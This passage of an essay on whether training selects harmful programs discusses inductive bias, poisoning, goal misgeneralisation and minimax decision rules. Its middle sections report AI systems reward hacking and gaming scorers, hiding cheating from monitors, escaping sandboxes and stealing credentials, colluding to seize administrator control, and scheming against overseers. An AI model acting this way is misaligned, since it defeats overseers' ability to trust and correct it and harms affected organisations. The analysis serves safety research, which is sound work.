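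Researchers can directly sample the linear classifiers that fit a training set. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, drew 10,000 random linear classifiers that fit 350 images of handwritten zeros and ones. Nearly all of them classified at least 95% of 5,000 test images correctly. On a harder task, telling shirts from trousers, about 60% of the classifiers reached 95% accuracy and nearly all reached 92%. The researchers then added as many as 433 artificial points designed to mislead, and found a classifier for zeros and ones that fit both the original images and the added points but was wrong on nearly every test image. A bound on the worst classifier that fits the training images would therefore be almost useless, even though a typical one is very good.

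What counts as "typical" depends on the choice of measure, as it did with Bertrand's chords. Theisen and colleagues treat all directions of the weight vector as equally likely. They expect other reasonable choices to give much the same result, because any such choice gives zero probability to sets with zero volume. That argument doesn't rule out the bad classifiers, which take up a tiny but nonzero volume, so a training method could in principle produce one of them every time.

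Training can land in a tiny part of the fitting set that generalises better than the rest. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied two kinds of synthetic data with few examples relative to the number of dimensions. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of fitting classifiers perform about equally well, but when they ran gradient descent on the same problems, it did better than the vast majority. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) describes a similar situation in simplified network models, where most solutions generalise badly but simple algorithms still reach the much smaller number of wide, flat ones. Predictions based on volume alone would be wrong in such models. Treating training as a random draw of weights is therefore a good first approximation for some networks, but not a general rule.

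### Small explanations inside large networks

A random draw of weights favours good solutions partly because large networks contain many copies of small ones. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for networks with W units in each of D layers. Suppose a smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, closely approximates the target function. The large network can contain this smaller one, and many of the remaining weights can vary without changing its output. If the small network is stable enough, its own weights can vary slightly too. Together these settings have a large volume, and with enough data it exceeds the volume of the settings that fit the training data but generalise badly.

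Madhow and Wang then imagine picking uniformly among all the large networks that fit n examples, which they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. With high probability, the chance that the picked network errs on a new input is at most about

w·d·W·D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound gets worse as the network grows, but far more slowly than the number of weights.

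The result extends to a literal adversary with limited powers, who may alter m of the training labels by a bounded amount. The chosen network must fit the altered labels too, and the bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d / n. The damage grows with m but stays moderate while m is small compared with n.

Nobody can run this learning rule on a real network, and gradient descent may behave differently. But the theorem shows that a blind choice among weights doesn't have to produce bad results, even without a helpful optimiser, as long as a small network can compute the target.

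### How much room does a language model take up?

Scherlis and Nora Belrose, who wrote the parody with Pope, have tried to measure volumes in larger systems. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), they start from a trained network and estimate the probability that random starting weights would fall in a region around it where the network behaves almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

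Any particular network that has learned a lot will have a tiny region, and gradient descent doesn't find weights by drawing them at random, so that number doesn't mean that training was lucky. It is more informative to compare two networks that fit the same data. Scherlis and Belrose poisoned an image network with 3.4 million parameters, using the method of Huang's group. Its region was larger than an ordinary network's for much of training but ended up smaller. The drop below the ordinary network's came at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the validation images and the loss on the poison images also diverged sharply.

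The difference also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured the regions using clean training images, on which both networks behaved alike. This suggests a way to notice a bad program without knowing which inputs bring out the bad behaviour. They hope that such estimates could eventually help detect scheming. However, the poisoned network had to learn many wrong answers, which takes extra information and shrinks the region. A schemer might need much less extra information beyond the abilities a useful system already has, so its region could be about as large as a non-schemer's.

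They also doubt the simplest version of the volume hypothesis, in which the probability that training produces a network depends only on the network's starting probability and its loss. They call it "likely false" for real networks because optimisers don't spread out fairly within a basin, though they find it more plausible that training is fair between basins. Their estimates are uncertain because the method tends to give values that are too low, and there is no exact answer to check them against for a network of this size.

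A forecast needs the number of regions as well as their sizes, so even exact measurements of single regions would not be enough. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that individual solutions needn't have large volumes if there are many of them. If each good basin is 10^10,000 times larger than each bad one, bad basins have to outnumber good ones by the same factor to be equally probable under a random draw. Numbers of this size are ordinary in spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Random sampling adds up all the regions automatically, so the small experiments are more informative on this point than the large one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the set of starting weights from which training arrives at a given behaviour. That would come very close to measuring Q itself, but they leave it to future work.

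### What a matching test set leaves out

All the accuracy figures so far come from test examples drawn in the same way, or nearly the same way, as the training examples. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they agree on the training set and on 100 test images. If the test set for the SmartVault's reporter contained only plans that humans can judge, the direct translator and the human simulator would also count as one function. Such an experiment could show that this function has 99% of the probability, but not how that 99% is divided between the two.

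The theorem by Madhow and Wang has the same gap. Its error rate is measured against whatever function produced the labels, on inputs from the training distribution. If two small networks agree on all those inputs and disagree elsewhere, either can serve as the small network in the proof. The six speech-recognition models, which were almost indistinguishable on audiobooks but far apart on other recordings, show how large such disagreement can be.

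A strong bias can also work against the developers when it disfavours the program they want. Huang and colleagues designed a problem to show this, in which a simple circle separates red points from blue ones. With a wide gap between the inner rings of points, networks reliably learned the circle. When the gap was narrow, a circle would have had to pass very close to many points, so slight changes in the weights would misclassify them. The same preference that had produced good results on the spiral then led networks trained from two random seeds to draw contorted boundaries that stayed away from most of the points.

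### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In the training levels used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, which was the only reward.

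Going for the coin and going to the end earn the same reward on these levels. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent, the program that controls the character, often missed the coin and carried on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same result, in which the agent typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level.

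A plausible explanation is that "go to the end" is simpler, because it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. The 2021 paper makes a related point about another game, in which an agent moves through mazes and can collect lines or gems: going for the gems is a failure only if the developers wanted lines. A consistent preference for one program over another can be unrelated to what anyone intended.

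How bad the selected program is depends on how we measure harm. The program keeps the skills it learned, so it can still get past enemies on its way to the end of the level, while a program chosen to fail at everything would not. But if only coins count, running past the coin is just as bad as dying at the start. Training can therefore come close to the worst score on some inputs without any search for bad programs.

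Changing the training data fixes most of the problem. The 2021 experimenters trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of levels, and found that the agents misgeneralised less as this share rose. Suppose the coin is in a random place in 10% of levels, and an agent heading for the end misses half of those coins. Its average reward is then 9.5 instead of 10. "Go to the end" now earns less reward than "get the coin", so training can favour the latter.

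The replication also trained an agent on levels with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and that agent could find coins anywhere in a level. The training levels didn't guarantee this. A program that runs to the last fifth of the level and looks for a coin there would have earned full reward in training and failed on every coin further left. A worst-case analysis would have rejected the new levels for that reason, just as it would have rejected the old ones. It took an experiment to show that the old levels led to the wrong program and the new ones to the right one.

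*CoinRun* (2023) studies a different repair. It kept the coin at the right-hand end of the level throughout ordinary training, then had the agent continue learning on the test levels without any reward information. The paper reports that the agent generalised correctly. The test levels don't indicate which goal is intended, but they do include situations in which the coin is not at the end of the level.

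Both repairs require levels in which the two goals differ. Such levels are easy to provide when the developers already suspect that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The vault's owner has a harder task, because she cannot label the cases of perfect tampering and may not know which other differences between the two reporters would matter. The CoinRun agent fails even though the reward is correct on every training level, which is a separate problem from cases such as reward hacking, where the training signal itself rewards the wrong behaviour.

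### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

A more recent example comes from fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a finished language model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. If those examples contain bad behaviour in one area, such as code with security holes, the model may begin to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

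Every program that fits such examples misbehaves in the narrow area they cover, but the programs differ in what they do elsewhere. One might write insecure code and otherwise answer as before, while another might have become harmful more generally. The examples don't require this broader harmfulness, but fine-tuning can produce something like it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for solutions that fit equally well but did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong runs that were better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss.

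Perhaps a narrow program fits the examples just as well and the inductive bias steers training away from it. Or perhaps no narrow program within reach fits as well, in which case the loss determines which program is selected. A failed search can't distinguish these explanations, and this search covered only one task. One could test them by reversing the poisoning method. This would mean adding a term to the loss that favors normal answers on other subjects, then checking whether the loss on the narrow examples still falls as far. If it does, a narrow program that fits as well was within reach, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't select it.

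Other results suggest that the model's earlier training is part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the internal activity that evaluation questions produced in models before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted internal activity in similar directions for the training and evaluation prompts. The model seems to have already represented the two kinds of prompt in overlapping ways, so that a change made for one carried over to the other. This resembles the effect of the starting weights on CIFAR-10, except that nobody prepared these weights to produce bad behavior. Estimates of volume under random starting weights may therefore be a poor guide to fine-tuned models.

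Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment after fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions. Someone who knew only the fine-tuning examples might have expected a narrow change, and someone who assumed an adversary would have expected every answer to be as harmful as possible. Being able to predict the answers therefore matters for forecasting. Selection that is far from adversarial can still favour a program the developers did not want, and the unevenness seems to follow from how the model already represented the questions.

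## When does training favour harmful programs?

In CoinRun, the reward was correct on every training level but couldn't distinguish the two goals. Training can also go wrong more predictably, when the signal itself favours a program that the developers don't want. We may not know which program training will select in that case, but calling us ignorant would be misleading, because we know something about which kind of program it favours.

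Selection and harm can become linked in at least four ways:

- The rewards or labels contain errors, and some programs profit from them.
- Developers keep only the models that pass their tests, and the tests have gaps.
- Somebody deliberately corrupts the training data.
- A trained model works against the people who oversee it.

Someone who corrupts the training data is an adversary of the training process. A model that works against its overseers is also an adversary, but an ordinary training process can produce one.

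### Paying for the wrong thing

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting an error in how it is measured, rather than by doing the task. Let R(f) be the measured reward of program f, and let β be the strength of selection. A simple model of what the reward does is

Q'(f) = Q(f)·exp(βR(f)) / Z

Q is the selection distribution without the reward, and Q' is the distribution with it. Z is the average of exp(βR) under Q, and it makes the probabilities in Q' add up to 1. The programs no longer all score equally on the training signal, so the formula covers every program the method might produce.

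Suppose that 1% of programs under Q exploit an error, and that β times their reward advantage is 5. Selection multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, raising them from 1:99 to 148:99. Their share rises from 1% to about 60%. It would be 17% if the product were 3, and 92% if it were 7.

Exploiters' initial rarity gives us only limited protection. If they start at 1%, they reach half of the total when the product is 4.6. If they start at one in a million, the product must be 13.8, only three times as large. In practice, rarity gives some further protection, because training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries.

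Even so, the reward is not an adversary. The next table adds a program that fails at the task and causes a disaster, with made-up figures for reward and harm. The last four columns give each program's probability.

| Program | Reward | Harm | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 93.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| Exploits the error | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
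| Causes a disaster | −1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| **Expected harm** | | | **0.11** | **0.08** | **0.60** | **1.00** |

Weak selection lowers expected harm here, because it removes most of the disastrous programs before the exploiters become common. Stronger selection then raises expected harm towards 1, whereas an adversary choosing from the same three programs would cause 100 units of harm. The two differ because, as β grows, selection converges on the program with the highest measured reward, and the most harmful program may score badly.

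The change in expected harm has an exact form. If w(f) = exp(βR(f))/Z is the factor by which selection multiplies a program's probability, then

expected harm under Q' − expected harm under Q = covariance of h and w under Q

A reward makes training more dangerous exactly when the programs it promotes tend to be more harmful than the others. Whether they are depends on the particular error in the reward.

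A training error can have a noticeable effect and still promote only harmless behaviour. Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review of the evidence. According to Rogero, OpenAI built a reward model to give its models a "Nerdy" persona, and this reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on that reward talked about goblins, OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with the habit.

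### Mistakes in the vault's labels

The SmartVault's two reporters fit the training data equally well only if people label every case correctly. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, because a human produced them. If a thief's fake image fools the labeller into writing "the diamond is safe", the human simulator predicts that label and the direct translator doesn't.

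Suppose each reporter assigns a probability of 99% to the answer it favours, and let R be the logarithm of the probability that a reporter assigns to all the labels together. With β = 1, each label on which the labeller was fooled multiplies the human simulator's odds relative to the direct translator by 0.99/0.01 = 99. If the human simulator starts with a probability of 1%, one such label raises it to 50% and two raise it to 99%.

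Only predictable labelling mistakes have this effect. If a labeller understands what happened but presses the wrong button, a reporter that works out what a person would conclude gets the label wrong, and so does one that reports what happened. Both incur the same loss, so their relative odds don't change. Careless labelling is therefore less of a problem than honest mistakes about hard cases.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. If labellers are fooled in one case in 1,000, then 10,000 cases contain about 10 of these mistakes and 100,000 contain about 100. Each new batch therefore adds to the evidence for the wrong program, whereas new data might favour either of two programs that fit equally well.

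The comparison leaves out a third reporter that translates honestly but has a list of exceptions for the mislabelled cases. It fits the labels as well as the human simulator does. Picking out one case among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so ten exceptions add roughly 130 bits to the program, probably far less than a model of human reasoning would. A preference for short programs could therefore favour this reporter if there are only a few mistakes. But every mistake lengthens the list, and enough of them would make this reporter longer than the human simulator, whose size stays the same. Developers who know roughly how often their labellers are fooled, and how, have some idea which program is shorter.

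### How often do current models exploit errors?

Recent language models mostly reward hack by cheating on programming tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected many cases from OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism for measuring its running time.

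METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where the model could read the whole scoring function, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task METR saw it in every run. The second set may also have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the visible scoring function.

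o3 seems to have known what it was doing. After it had produced the plan to copy the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. METR also added different instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times:

| Added instruction | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
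| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, each run counts for five percentage points, so the differences between the rows are too small to mean much. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

The model earns no reward in these tests. METR assumes that the tests resemble the training environments and treats the model's behaviour as evidence of what training rewarded. This evidence is indirect, but the alternative explanation is weak. Older cases could be explained by the system not understanding what people wanted, which doesn't work well for a model that can describe what they wanted.

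The problem has continued with later models. Rogero cites a METR report from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at some very hard programming tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had run on its standard setup. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. A training process that used the same scorers and missed the cheating would count it as success, as the 270-hour estimate does.

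In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to search records of its cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. Every model it examined had tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and the institute concludes that the details of training have a large influence. These results fit better with the idea that cheating depends on which errors a developer's rewards contain and how hard training selects on them than with the idea that cheating simply comes with intelligence.

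### A model trained on broken environments

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested more directly what such rewards select for. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model as large as the company's Opus series on 80 environments from its real training runs that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run in which nobody tried hard to prevent cheating.

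The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and then did worse things in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint from which training started never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

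However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or where bad behaviour would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current episode. An adversary choosing the most harmful program would be very unlikely to choose one whose bad behaviour stops when there is no grader. The harm is still severe, because systems that do real work often have something that looks like a grader.

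The comparison with the starting checkpoint can't by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training, because Hacker-Opus had been through more reinforcement learning of every kind. A better control would receive the same training with the errors repaired. Researchers at the UK institute used one when they tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, with publicly available models.

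In the 2025 study, according to the replication, Anthropic told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or in training documents, and then trained it on programming tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Rogero says that this misbehaviour included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research, and that later training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

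In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks that allowed three known cheats, such as making a program exit before the tests could fail. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

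The effects on other behaviour were uneven. Averaged over six tests, the Olmo models trained on the documents misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, mostly in one test of whether they would frame a colleague. One 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time. But its control, trained in the same way with the cheats disabled, had also drifted towards misbehaviour, so less of the effect can be attributed to cheating. The larger Olmo model showed a clear increase over its control. In another setting, which combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to broader misbehaviour, but how far it spreads depends on the model and can't be predicted from the reward alone.

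It is less certain whether reward hacking explains actual incidents. In 2026 Anthropic examined cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error left the exercises connected to the internet. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while insisting in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic searched the training data for the cause of this biased reasoning and found no single one. If the reinforcement learning environments had directly rewarded biased reasoning, its rate should have risen during training, but it did not. However, the search did not cover the cause of the model's general willingness to do harm for the sake of a task, and the experiment with Hacker-Opus makes reward hacking a more plausible cause of that.

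### Equal rewards, different motives

Even a perfectly known reward does not fully determine which program training selects. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict what will motivate AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by its lead author, describes the model in terms of cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's internal processing that drive its actions. Some patterns lead to actions that cause those patterns to be reinforced. The model predicts that the patterns most effective at causing their own selection are the most likely to have influence once the system is in use.

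To apply it, one draws a causal graph, with arrows from a pattern to its actions and on to their consequences, such as passing a test, receiving a reward and having influence in deployment. One then asks which motives would lead a system to take the actions that end in that influence. Three kinds do well:

- **Fitness-seekers** want the influence itself, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
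- **Schemers** want the influence because it will help them to achieve some other, long-term goal.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that happened to pay in training, such as flattering users or writing the expected test results into a program.

All three would exploit an error in the reward whenever doing so increased their reward. The list excludes a system that does the task as intended and declines to cheat, because it would get less reward wherever cheating works. The model therefore makes a definite prediction about behaviour in training but does not determine the motive behind it.

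If a schemer and a kludge earn equal rewards, the reward doesn't change the odds between them, which depend only on the inductive bias, as in Byrnes's argument about equally good training results. But the reward does make exploiters as a group more common. If one in ten of the original exploiters was a schemer, schemers rise from 0.1% of all programs to 6%, although the reward never favoured scheming over any other reason for cheating.

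The motives matter because they lead to different behaviour later. If a system that wants reward becomes much more capable, it has a reason to find new ways of getting reward, including manipulating people or taking control. A schemer may try to disable oversight when it gets a good opportunity. A kludge will probably repeat habits that worked in training rather than pursue a wholly new strategy. Someone who observes only that a model cheats can't tell which behaviour to expect.

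Some experiments help to separate them. In one that Rogero summarises, OpenAI and Apollo Research told versions of o3 what users wanted and what a grading algorithm rewarded, and made the two conflict. The model favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as reinforcement learning progressed. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar shift, from following direct instructions towards following hints about the reward. Fixed habits can't easily explain why a model changes its behaviour when told what the grader rewards. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and allows that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other objective. The first would make it a fitness-seeker and the second a schemer.

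Hacker-Opus also looks like a fitness-seeker. In its written reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and its good behaviour elsewhere is what we would expect if it cared only about reward in the current task. The tests that showed this good behaviour can't rule out a careful schemer, which would behave well in them too. But a careful schemer would probably not have attacked other organisations so openly in front of people who could retrain it.

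In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats and earns the same rewards, but afterwards it misbehaves less in other settings than a model trained without being told this. The technique is imperfect and nobody fully understands why it works, but it shows that rewarding the same actions can produce quite different programs, depending on how the prompt presents those actions.

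The behavioural selection model has limits that its lead author acknowledges. It leaves out how a system's reflection on its own motives affects them, though this might be the main influence on those motives. It also treats selection as ending with training, but the motives of systems that share memories or communicate could change while the systems are in use, much as human culture has shaped motives that natural selection doesn't explain.

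### What gets past the tests

Developers also select among finished models. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 90 are fine, 8 misbehave openly, and 2 misbehave in ways the tests can't detect. If the tests catch nine in ten of the open cases and pass everything else, 92.8 candidates remain on average, of which 2.8 are bad. The tests are worth using because they reduce the share of bad models from 10% to about 3%, but most of the remaining bad models are now ones they can't detect.

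The tests become less useful if developers keep changing the training until a model passes, because the test result then becomes, in effect, part of the reward. In the earlier example, 1% of programs exploit an error. Suppose nine-tenths of these do it crudely and the rest subtly. The developers add a monitor and a penalty that cancels the advantage of the crude cheats, but the monitor never detects the subtle ones.

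| | Honest | Crude cheats | Subtle cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Selection without the monitor | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| Selection with the monitor | 86% | 0.8% | 13% |

The monitor reduces cheating from 60% to about 14%, but it doubles the share of subtle cheats. Detected cheating falls to less than 1%, which would look like near-complete success. Fixing the error itself would remove both kinds of advantage. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scorer and then fixing them, instead of punishing the model.

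METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought this especially plausible partly because OpenAI had reported attempts by Sol to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall in visible misbehaviour is reassuring only if the developers haven't been selecting for models that hide it, and an outside evaluator usually can't check that.

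Models can learn to conceal cheating even when training includes no monitor and no penalty for admitting it. When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, some models still learned to cheat but claimed in their reasoning to be solving the problem properly.

Anthropic's incidents show how a gap in the tests can let a bad model through without such pressure. Its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After building one, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. The newer models may be safer, but they took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, so we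 can't be sure how they would behave in a real case. One of the company's monitors would also have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

### Real adversaries

If someone deliberately alters training data, adversarial selection is no longer just a way of modelling ignorance, because a real person is choosing examples to achieve an aim. But the attacker usually controls only part of the data and can't choose the final weights, so the inductive bias still affects the outcome. The theorem by Madhow and Wang shows that, for an idealised learner, the damage from a limited number of altered labels can stay moderate. The key factor is how much access the attacker has, which developers can investigate and restrict.

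*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* includes a scenario in which a terrorist joins the team that labels the data. Shlegeris doesn't think this is a likely route to disaster, but he thinks perhaps 100 other scenarios are about as plausible and that some people should work on eliminating them. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. This argument depends on the scenarios' actual probabilities, and it would fail if each were a hundred times smaller.

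If a trained model works against its overseers, that tells us about the model, but the process that produced it may have had no aim. Evolution, for example, has no aims, yet it produced animals that set ambushes. Training could similarly produce a schemer because schemers are common under Q, because an error in the reward happened to favour them, or through bad luck. None of these explanations involves a search for the most harmful program, and we would need separate evidence to decide between them.

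However, a model can affect the training that shapes its successors or its own later versions. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI removed the access and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate. Because training continued while these exploits were succeeding, it could reinforce them. A schemer in that position could go further and behave in whatever way it expected to preserve its goals, so an adversary would partly control selection from then on. But this can happen only after training has produced a schemer, so it can't explain how the first one arose.

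## Should someone who is ignorant act as if facing an adversary?

Most training runs have no saboteur, and a schemer cannot have arranged its own creation. The SmartVault's owner can accept both points and still not know whether to rely on her reporter. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for acting without knowing the probabilities, and some of these rules treat the unknown as if an opponent had chosen it.

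Suppose a learned program is either benign or harmful, and its developer must deploy it or hold it back. Deploying it causes no loss if the program is benign and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. Holding it back causes a loss of 10 either way.

| | Benign program | Harmful program | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### A game against nature

The minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest, so the developer holds back. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, built a general theory of statistics around rules of this kind. A statistician doesn't know the true probability distribution F behind her data, but she knows that it belongs to some class Ω. She picks a decision function δ, a plan for what to observe and what to conclude. Its risk r(F, δ) is the expected loss from her final decision plus the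 expected cost of the observations. The minimax solution is the δ that minimises

max r(F, δ), over all F in Ω

Wald pointed out that this has the same structure as a two-player game in which Nature picks F, the statistician picks δ, neither sees the other's choice, and Nature wins what the statistician loses, r(F, δ). He said the comparison is imperfect because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. But since the statistician doesn't know Nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the statistician to behave as if Nature did.

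Wald endorsed minimax solutions cautiously. He thought they seemed reasonable when there is no prior distribution over Ω or the statistician doesn't know it. He didn't need a stronger endorsement, because he also wanted them for proving theorems about which decision functions are worth considering, and those theorems hold whether or not Nature is an adversary.

For a trained network, Nature could choose either the learned program itself or the selection distribution Q. If every Q is allowed, the two versions are equivalent, because the worst Q puts all its weight on the most harmful program.

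### Caution without believing the worst

The developer could reach the same decision with an ordinary forecast. If she gives the harmful program probability p, deploying has an expected loss of 100p and holding back has a loss of 10, so she should hold back whenever p is above 10%. Someone who thinks the program is 80% likely to be benign would hold back, because deploying would have an expected loss of 20. So would someone who could say only that the probability of harm is between 3/8 and 3/4, as in the three-bit example.

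More generally, if a harmful program causes a loss of H and holding back causes a loss of c, the cut-off probability is c/H. If H were 10,000 instead of 100, the cut-off would be one in 1,000. High stakes can therefore justify a lot of caution even if we don't assume an adversary.

The minimax rule and minimizing expected loss lead to different choices when harm is improbable. At p = 1%, deploying has an expected loss of 1, but the minimax rule still requires holding back, and would even if p were one in a billion. It would also require holding back if that meant a loss of 99, because deploying could mean a loss of 100. Under this rule, even good evidence about p matters to a developer only if it rules out harmful programs altogether.

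### Paying for information

The statistician Leonard Savage thought the rule too pessimistic. His main objection, according to Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015), was that someone who follows it might choose to ignore even "extensive" information.

This happens in the deployment example. Suppose the developer can buy a perfect test for harmful programs at a price of c. After testing, she would deploy a benign program, for a loss of c, and hold back a harmful one, for a loss of 10 + c. Her worst loss with the test is therefore 10 + c, compared with 10 if she holds back without testing, so under the minimax rule she should pay nothing for the test. If she instead thought harm had a probability of 1/2, the test would cut her expected loss from 10 to 5 + c, and she should pay up to 5.

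Savage suggested applying minimax to regret, which is the loss from an action minus the smallest loss possible in the same situation. If the program is harmful, the smallest possible loss is 10, so holding back brings no regret and deploying brings a regret of 90.

| | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If she has to pick one row, she holds back again. But she can do slightly better by leaving the decision to chance. If she deploys with probability d, her expected regret is 10(1 − d) if the program is benign and 90d if it is harmful. The first falls as d rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

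10(1 − d) = 90d, which gives d = 0.1

Her expected regret is then 9 in either case. (Randomising doesn't help with ordinary minimax. Her expected loss from a harmful program is 10 + 90d, which is smallest when d is 0.)

The figure of 9 is her expected regret before she rolls a ten-sided die. If the roll leads her to deploy a harmful program, her regret is the full 90. Releasing the program to a tenth of its users gives the same figures without a die, provided that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be true of transcription errors, but not of a program that needs only one opportunity to do its damage.

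Minimax regret does give the perfect test a value. With the test, her regret is c whichever kind of program she has, so she should pay anything up to 9. But Sadler notes that Parmigiani later suggested that minimax regret has the same flaw as ordinary minimax. Adding a second kind of harmful program reproduces the flaw.

Suppose a test detects some harmful programs but not others. If it detects one, the developer won't deploy the program. If it doesn't, the program may be benign or may be harmful in a way the test can't detect, so she faces the same problem as before. The best she can do is deploy with probability 0.1, and her greatest expected regret is 9 plus the price of the test, so she should pay nothing for it.

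Now suppose that 90% of programs are benign, 9.9% are detectably harmful and 0.1% are undetectably harmful. Without the test, both deploying and holding back have an expected loss of 10. With the test, she deploys unless the alarm sounds, and her expected loss is 0.099 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.09. The test is therefore worth 8.91 to anyone who knows these proportions, but it is worth nothing under minimax regret because one harmful program in a hundred gets past it. Most tests of AI systems are imperfect in this way, so this flaw in minimax regret matters in practice.

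Regret has another odd feature, which is that an option nobody takes can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer could also deploy more widely, gaining 85 if the program is benign and losing 200 if it is harmful. The best result with a benign program is now a gain of 85, so the regrets become:

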